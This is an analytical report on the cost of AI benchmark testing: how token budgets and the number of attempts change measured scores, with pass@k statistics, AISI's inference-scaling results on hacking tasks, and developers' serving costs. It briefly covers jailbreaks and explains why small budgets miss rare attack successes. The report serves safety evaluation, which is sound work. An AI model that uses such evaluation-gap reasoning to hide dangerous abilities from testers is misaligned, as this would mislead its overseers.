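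The cost of testing makes it hard to find out whether a more expensive effort setting is worth paying for. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at the more expensive xhigh setting. This difference could easily be chance. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting "due to budget constraints", and their follow-up with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, also records one attempt per task and calls this common practice.

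*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with older models. Its abstract says that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The detailed result is slightly weaker, with accuracy lower or unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

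That result may not hold for newer models, and Artificial Analysis' figures suggest the opposite for at least one.

On its index, GPT-6 Astra scored higher at each step up in effort. Testers who want to measure a recent model's best performance therefore have to pay for the highest effort settings, even though the model sometimes fails tasks at those settings that it solves at a cheaper one.

### What whole benchmarks cost

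The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. Runs of ScienceAgentBench, the leaderboard's cheapest benchmark, cost $13 on average, while runs of Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out 300 tasks on websites, averaged more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire project.

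The cost also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives these examples from the leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Agent | Cost of one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | the leaderboard's general-purpose agent with o3 at medium effort | $2,829 | 28.5% |
| GAIA | a different agent | $1,686 | 57.6% |
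| Online Mind2Web | Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,577 | 40% |
| Online Mind2Web | SeeAct with GPT-5 at medium effort | $171 | 42% |

The most expensive GAIA run got half the accuracy of one that cost 40% less. Exgentic, another project, spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found that costs on identical tasks varied by up to a factor of 33. Testers often don't know in advance which scaffold suits a new model, so they spend part of the budget finding out.

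PaperBench costs more because its tasks are much longer. An agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. With o1 as the agent, each paper cost about $400 in API fees, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with o3-mini added $66 a paper, or $1,320. With the rental of a graphics processor for 12 hours per paper, one evaluation came to roughly $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's attempts. Because many groups couldn't afford the full version, OpenAI made a reduced one that checks only the agent's code, without running it, and costs about $4,200.

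Token prices are only part of the cost of some tests. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions and get 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One round with o1-preview cost about $5,500. About half of that paid for the processors, and the rest paid for 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens through the API.

Nearly all these figures are for a single attempt at each task. Doing every run on the leaderboard eight times, to see how reliably the agents perform, would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. On PaperBench, evaluating one agent eight times would cost about $76,000, and evaluating six models three times each would cost about $171,000. Caching saves little on repeats, because separate attempts share only their opening prompts. The leaderboard's team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

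### Falling prices and rising test costs

A given level of AI performance is also getting much cheaper each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

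Testing the newest models can become more expensive even as token prices fall. Suppose tokens become five times cheaper, but a new model sets a record by using 50 times as many as the previous record-holder. Testing the new model then costs ten times as much as testing the old one did. Reaching the old score costs a fifth of what it did, or less if a more efficient model can now reach it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending.

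A company can avoid the rising cost by switching to a cheaper model that does the work well enough, but someone testing the newest model, such as GPT-6 Astra, has to run that model. The savings from switching can be very large. In a mid-2026 chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 3 cents a task, while the models that scored higher cost between 40 cents and $3.

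Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing of new abilities costs millions of dollars a year, but that many people will soon be able to afford the same abilities. Testers who wait for the price to fall would learn about a dangerous ability at about the same time as the people who might misuse it, which would defeat the purpose of a safety test.

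A fixed grant therefore buys less testing each year. Originally, $40,000 bought 21,730 attempts. If the leaderboard's costs rose at the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, the same amount would buy about 7,200 attempts a year later at the low end of the range, and about 1,200 at the high end.

Those rates are rough. The paper's samples include only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. Two of the three benchmarks consist of separate questions, so they provide little evidence about agents. Not every new model costs more to test. GPT-6.2 Astra costs less per task than GPT-6 Astra, as the last section showed. GPT-6 Astra's list prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only about 60% more per task on Artificial Analysis' index because it used fewer tokens.

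The evidence that costs are falling also has gaps. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no clear fall in the last seven months of that period. The entire fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices. Zhu concludes that the data "do not establish" a decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what a tester pays.

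This doesn't show that the price per task has stayed the same. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months. A rival estimate by Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The series cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, and Zhu says the data can't test it.

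## What does a small budget hide about a model's ability?

A tester whose grant buys less each year has to run fewer attempts or stop each one sooner. Running fewer attempts hides what the model does only rarely, and stopping sooner hides anything that takes it many tokens. A tester who spends 100 million tokens on a single attempt will probably miss an attack that works one time in 20. Splitting those tokens equally among a hundred attempts won't reveal an attack that takes 30 million.

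### Why a few attempts miss rare successes

The first section gave the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. Testers don't know p. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. (On average it comes out too low.) They ran n attempts, counted the c successes, and used this instead:

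pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the successful attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%.

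Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with 200 attempts at each problem. Codex solved one of their example problems 17% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. With ten attempts, a tester would have an 84% chance of seeing the first solved at least once, but only a 5% chance of seeing the second solved.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimator works only if the tester has run at least k attempts. A tester with 34 attempts can't use it to estimate the chance of at least one success in 100.

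### What zero successes can rule out

A tester who sees no successes can still put an upper limit on p. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of n straight failures would be less than 5%.

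At $145 per attempt, $5,000 buys 34 attempts on GPT-6 Astra. If all of them fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. The monthly cap on OpenAI's top tier allows 1,379 attempts, which would cost $200,000 and lower that upper bound to about 0.2% if they all failed.

An attacker can also make more attempts than the tester. If the true success rate is at the upper limit implied by the tester's clean result, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes a tenth as many still has a 26% chance. A clean result is therefore reassuring only about people who will try far fewer times than the tester.

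These limits also hold only if every attempt was at the same task. Spread over 50 tasks, 1,379 attempts come to about 27 each, and the limit for any one task is about 11%. The tester could pool the results and conclude that the average success rate across the 50 tasks is below 0.2%, but the model could still succeed 10% of the time on one task, possibly a serious attack, and never on the other 49.

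It also matters whether the attempts are independent. If the tester forgot to install a tool that the task needs, all 1,379 attempts will fail for the same reason, and the tester will learn nothing about the model from them.

### What repeated sampling showed in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied how much repeated attempts can change a score. They gave several open models up to 10,000 attempts at each maths or programming problem and measured the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%.

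Extra attempts can change which model looks best. With one attempt in the same scaffold, GPT-4o fixed 24% of the bugs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7%, both well ahead of DeepSeek. With five attempts, DeepSeek fixed 29.6%, and the five together cost less than a third as much as one attempt by GPT-4o.

Sampling didn't help every model. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the problems on a competitive-programming benchmark in 10,000 attempts per problem. By the 3/n rule, their success rate on any one problem was probably below 0.03%.

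Coverage counts a problem as solved even if only one of 10,000 answers is right, so it is useful only if somebody can pick out that answer. On a set of maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Hackers can usually tell which attempt worked because it gets them in, so coverage on hacking tests is close to what an attacker could achieve.

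Repeated attempts can also make a model look better than it is. A model that guesses at random on four-choice questions gets 25% right on one attempt, but has a 94% chance of getting any given question right at least once in ten attempts. *The Capability Frontier* describes how a single run underestimates ability, while taking the best of several noisy runs overestimates it.

### Why a few attempts don't predict many

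Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a smooth curve, which they modelled as exp(a × k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted to each model and benchmark. Later work showed why testers can get wrong estimates if they save money by running ten attempts and extending the curve to 1,000.

By the formula for pass@k, the chance of failing at any one problem should shrink exponentially as attempts increase, but the average over a whole benchmark can improve much more slowly, following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of very hard problems slow down the average. Where a model had no such problems, the power law disappeared. For example, jailbreaking (using prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) eventually worked on Llama 3 8B for every prompt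 in one test, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

An average success rate can be misleading. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a set 40% of the time and the other half 0.2% of the time, for an average of about 20% on one attempt. If every task had a 20% success rate, pass@10 would be 89%. The true figure is 51%, because the model solves nearly all the easier tasks within ten attempts and almost none of the hard ones.

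A small sample is least accurate on the hard tasks, which determine how much further the score can rise. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, n attempts can't distinguish between success rates below 1/n. After ten attempts each, tasks with success rates of 2%, 0.1% and zero will usually all show no successes.

Kazdan and colleagues found statistical faults in fitting a straight line to early results on a logarithmic scale. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A pattern that dominates the first few attempts can also fade later. The researchers instead fitted a distribution of difficulty across problems, and their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their method still assumes that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply to a model that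 learns from its failures and tries again.

### Attempts that stop too soon

A model's success rate p also depends on how long each attempt may last. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, tested this on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (agent steps). Both compacted the agent's history so the agent could continue that long.

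In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models often stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. The newest models, from November 2025, made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers usually allowed.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million, can cost as much as the first 25 million tokens and still adds only about five points.

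AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's cost less than $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. These are modest sums for one attempt, but testers need many. AISI has a suite of 71 hacking tasks and makes five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, that comes to $3,550 per model. If every attempt cost as much as the $145 example on GPT-6 Astra, which also uses 50 million tokens, it would come to about $51,500. And five failures at a task still leave room for a success rate of 45%. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few attempts, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

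AISI listed three limitations. The study covered only hacking tasks, and it couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It also had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could change with more data.

The study also describes cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed for choosing a budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. But a tester who picks the budget with the lowest cost per success can still miss many successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $3 each produce 30 successes, and 100 longer ones at $10 each produce 38. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $26, and a tester who chose the cheaper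 option would miss eight successes.

### Longer tasks need longer attempts

AISI followed this up in July with tests in more fields, reported in *More compute, more capability*. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks, the researchers looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. They found that when a task takes a skilled person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though there was a lot of variation around this trend.

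A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At the mix of token prices in the $145 example, 30 million tokens cost $87 on GPT-6 Astra, much less than a security expert would charge for 20 hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models are doing bigger jobs, and they may also be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same job. A $10 cap can hide an agent's ability to do jobs far more cheaply than a person.

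Testing with a small token budget can greatly understate a model's time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, AISI estimated this horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the time horizon seemed to double every five months with the smaller budget, for example, it would seem to double about every three months with the larger one. An outsider who keeps the same cap from year to year to make results comparable may therefore underestimate progress as well as ability.

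Some testers would like to avoid long attempts by using results on short tasks to predict performance on long ones. Toby Ord proposed a simple theory in 2025 that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under this theory, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later data seemed to show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the usual time-horizon curves can't establish this, because the same pattern appears if some tasks are easier for agents than others. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate the two explanations, but a tester with a small budget will have cut those repeats.

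### Where longer attempts stop helping

AISI's July post also reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The gain looks much smaller in the post's underlying technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The table shows how much the average score rose when they raised the token budgets from the levels testers typically use to much higher ones.

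| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
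| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two results for software are compatible because they have different starting points. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the typical range, which is 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, while AISI's post reports the gain from 1 million. A tester who can afford only a million tokens per attempt loses a lot on these benchmarks, but one who can afford the top of the typical range loses almost nothing. The 25% is also probably a relative increase, such as from 52% to 65%, because the post's 22% for maths and academic questions can't be in percentage points. Neither of those benchmarks gained more than 12 points on average in the paper.

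The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens.

These curves show what a model can do under favourable conditions. The model could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one, so a score could never fall as the budget grew. In half of the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

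More tokens also don't help a model that keeps repeating the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and 94% on FrontierMath ended this way, before using all their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of attempts used the whole budget, so a larger one might still have helped.

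METR also found plateaus in its original 2025 study of time horizons, which set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. In March, AISI acknowledged that METR's results might not show the same continued gains on all software tasks. The leaderboard finding in the last section, that more reasoning often failed to raise accuracy, also suggests a plateau for older models.

Joel Becker of METR, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, argues that testers are too quick to expect scores to plateau. METR's staff thought that early models would soon stop improving on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, because the models made such obvious mistakes. As METR collected more attempts, the scores kept rising with no sign of a plateau. Becker believes that several other benchmarks also let models spend too little. For example,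 a task in WeirdML, another machine-learning benchmark, might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in wages, while agents spend at most a few dollars on it.

RE-Bench supports Becker's argument less strongly than it first appears to. The line that didn't level off shows performance as the number of attempts increases, and Becker says in a footnote that performance within a single attempt typically does level off over time. He replies that a simple program could run many short attempts in sequence and keep the best. This works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their scores as they work, but it wouldn't work where nobody can tell which answer is best. Becker also says METR is unsure where the limits of token scaling are, or what kinds of task it doesn't help.

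### One long attempt or several short ones

A plateau in the length of an attempt doesn't rule out gains from making more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On HealthBench, where long attempts brought almost nothing, ten short ones raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. (They counted a score above the median as a success.)

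On SWE-Bench Pro, the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, and ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. Below that, each short attempt ended before it could make much progress. The newest models also gained less from splitting the tokens across attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

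*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) followed four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as fitting shapes into a small space or making a program run faster. These problems have no single right answer, so the researchers could see whether an agent's best solution was still improving. They compared that improvement with what the agent would gain by restarting and keeping the best result.

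The benefit of starting again can be calculated from the number of attempts. If one group contains n independent attempts and another contains m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first group contains the best one with probability n/(n + m). A group with ten times as many attempts as the other will contain the best one 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. This holds for any task, provided there are no ties.

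All four agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. At first, several gained more from continuing than they would have from restarting, but by the end all four would have gained more from restarting. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. By their ratings, the best of the three would beat one long session about 82% of the time and would beat the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time. This result covers only one problem, but it shows that a tester can lose performance by making attempts too long as well as too short.

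### Scores as a function of spending

In a note of 24 July 2026, METR set out ways to report results when the score depends on the budget. It treats the score as a function s(x), where x is what the agent spends in money, tokens or time. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 45% | 45% |
| $100 | 46% | 70% |

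Most tests report the score at one fixed level of spending. At $1 Model A scores twice as high as Model B, at $10 they are equal, and at $100 Model B is far ahead. A tester could also report the score at which a model levels off, the cost of reaching a given score, or how quickly the score is still rising. Model A levels off at about 46%, but Model B hasn't levelled off yet. Both models reach 45% for $10, but only Model B reaches 70% at any price in the table. Between $10 and $100, Model A gains one point and Model B gains 25.

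METR also describes measures that compare agents with people, such as the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. METR doesn't recommend one measure for every purpose, but says a single score is fine if performance barely changes beyond some reasonable level of spending.

A low cap can also help by keeping a test hard enough to tell good models apart. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its hacking tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons.

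Testers can draw the curve from one long attempt by recording the score at each level of spending, or they can run separate attempts with different budgets. METR warns that these methods may give different results. An agent that expects to work for a day may plan differently from one that expects to work for a week, so METR says testers should ideally tell the agent its budget. Recording one long attempt is much cheaper, but it may understate how well the agent would have done with a small budget it knew about.

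### When a capped score is close to the ceiling

A capped score is a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and converted the difference to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 58% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, its score is rising by about 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (2/log₁₀ 2). Anything below one point counted as a plateau. By that threshold, Terminal-Bench scores were still rising for all six models, and hacking scores were still rising for all ten models in AISI's suite.

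This check needs many attempts. With five attempts at each of 12 FrontierMath problems, one late success adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to the rate, so a single lucky attempt can make a plateau look like a rising curve. A tester who runs only a few attempts may also see no late successes by chance and conclude that the model has reached its limit.

Evaluators can also learn from how the failed attempts ended. If many ran out of tokens, the score probably understates the agent's ability, especially on tasks that take people many hours and let the agent check its own work. If nearly all ended with tokens to spare, a larger budget alone is unlikely to help, though the agent may be giving up too early. Becker notes that in PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a small model, some agents stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher.

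A model's score is close to its ceiling when neither longer attempts nor more attempts solve additional tasks, though that ceiling applies only to the scaffold and tools used. On HealthBench, longer attempts don't help, but more attempts do. SWE-Bench Pro comes closer to meeting both conditions for the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, since nearly doubling the largest usual budget added 0.3 points and splitting the tokens among ten attempts added about three.

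Outsiders can check their own tests this way, but they often can't check other people's. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of benchmark results, including developers' reports, and found that 42 didn't state the token budget and 34 didn't state how many attempts the tester made at each task.

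## How much more can a developer spend on the same test?

Missing token budgets matter because developers can test their own models on much better terms than their customers can. A developer probably pays between a seventh and two-thirds of what it charges for each token, and it can spend far more in total. The extra money makes very little difference on a cheap test, but it can change the result on long agent tasks.

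### What changes when the tester owns the machines

For a developer, the cost of an attempt (c) in the first section's formula becomes the cost of running the machines, the monthly spend cap (S) disappears, and the rate (R) depends on how many machines the company sets aside. The time available (T) is also longer, because a developer can start before release. OpenAI says its staff had GPT-6 Astra weeks before launch.

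Running attempts in parallel makes the biggest difference when each attempt is long. A developer with enough machines could run a thousand attempts of several hours each overnight, while a customer on OpenAI's Build tier can run only about six at a time.

### From list price to serving cost

Developers don't publish what a token costs them, so outsiders have to estimate it from company accounts. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in the first half of the year and took in $16.29 billion from them, so serving them cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

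OpenAI's costs look much higher. Citing The Information, 龙 (2026) reports in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* that OpenAI's cost of revenue in the first quarter, mainly for running models, was $3.5 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, or 61 cents per dollar of revenue.

The table applies both ratios to the long attempt on GPT-6 Astra that costs $145 at list price.

| Basis | Cost of the attempt | Attempts for $5,000 |
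|---|---|---|
| List price | $145 | 34 |
| OpenAI's ratio, first quarter of 2026 | $89 | 56 |
| Anthropic's ratio, first half of 2026 | $21 | 236 |

The true figure for Astra could lie outside this range because both ratios are company-wide averages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Anthropic's revenue comes from both metered tokens and fixed monthly subscriptions. A heavy subscriber can pay much less per token than an API customer, and a light one much more. OpenAI earns most of its money from consumers, so its average may be a poor guide to the ratio for its API.

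Published figures for OpenAI's 2025 margin differ, presumably because they count different costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives an adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of 33%. The accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, a margin of 43%.

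The one direct figure for tokens comes from OpenAI, which said in January 2026 that it had cut its cost of running models to less than $1 per million tokens, according to ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт*. The $145 attempt averages $2.90 per million tokens, so at $1 it would cost $50. But OpenAI's figure is older than Astra and presumably averages over many smaller models.

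These estimates all exclude the cost of creating the model. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) argues that this makes Anthropic's margin look better than it is, because models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Counting half of research and development as a serving cost (an arbitrary share, as OnlyCFO says) would lower the margin from 85% to about 55.5%. But a developer deciding whether to run one more test has already paid for training, so only the lower serving cost matters.

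The gap also changes quickly. Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). This means it spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of revenue, so an outsider who paid list price that year may have paid less for a test than it cost Anthropic to run. The margin rose to 12% by the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. Anthropic warns that the margin may fall again as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

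### What a developer gives up

Serving cost underestimates what a test costs the developer if customers are waiting for the same machines. Suppose an attempt costs $21 to run and takes capacity that customers would have bought for $145. The developer then loses $145 in sales, the same amount an outsider pays. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. OpenAI has had shortages too, and in 2025 it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice because demand was higher than it expected.

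A single test still costs very little compared with what these companies spend. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, the $40,000 that paid for the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cover less than two minutes of Anthropic's computing.

Developers run short of resources when they repeat tests during training. They save many versions of a model as they train it, called checkpoints, and may want to test each one. EleutherAI, a non-profit, released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models. PaperBench costs about $9,500 per run, so running it on 154 checkpoints of one model would cost nearly $1.5 million. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a finding that testing every checkpoint can cost more than the original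 training. That finding applies to small models like Pythia. The same article says the cost of testing still looks negligible compared with the $50 million to $100 million it can cost to train a leading model.

A developer could therefore afford to test its models much more heavily than any outsider, but it may not do so. A product team that wants a quick comparison with the last version has little reason to pay for a thousand attempts at each task.

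### What developers say about their own budgets

Some budgets developers report are small. Willison notes that OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs function. Most outsiders could afford four attempts at a task, but to reproduce the score they would also need to know how many tokens each attempt could use, which published results often leave out.

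The omissions are worse when a company announces discoveries instead of test scores. On 1 August 2026, about a month before Astra's release, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many problems it tried, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it solved ten out of 20 or ten out of 2,000. It also hasn't disclosed what the failures cost.

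### The o3 preview at six samples and at 1,024

The clearest public example of a developer's large budget is from December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows the model a few worked examples of a puzzle and asks for the answer grid to a new one. OpenAI asked for two settings, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs as they stand after later revisions:

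| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

(ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to the provider's API during a test.)

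Using 170 times as many tokens raised the score on those tasks by 11.8 percentage points. Each task took 1.3 minutes with six samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, so the larger test must have run many of its samples in parallel. OpenAI's Build tier currently limits Astra to a million tokens a minute, and at that rate the larger test would take about four days. Its $456,000 cost is more than the top tier's cap allows a developer to spend in two months.

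ARC Prize has changed its cost estimates several times because the preview never had a price of its own. At first it put the six-sample run on the public tasks at $6,677, or $17 a task, and gave no cost for the larger run, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded. These are the estimates for 1,024 samples since then:

- **Early estimate:** about $3,400 a task, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.
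- **March 2025:** up to $30,000, after ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model.
- **May 2025:** $20,000, in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on ARC Prize's second set of puzzles. It put the six-sample run at $200 a task.
- **December 2025:** $4,560, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

ARC Prize seems to have missed one row in the last revision. The page still lists $66,772 for six samples on the public tasks, almost exactly ten times the original figure, which suggests that the row uses the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 a task.

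These changes also affected whether the result qualified for the leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. The six-sample run on the semi-private tasks cost $2,680 by the latest estimate. At the May 2025 figure of $200 per task, it would have cost $20,000 and exceeded the limit.

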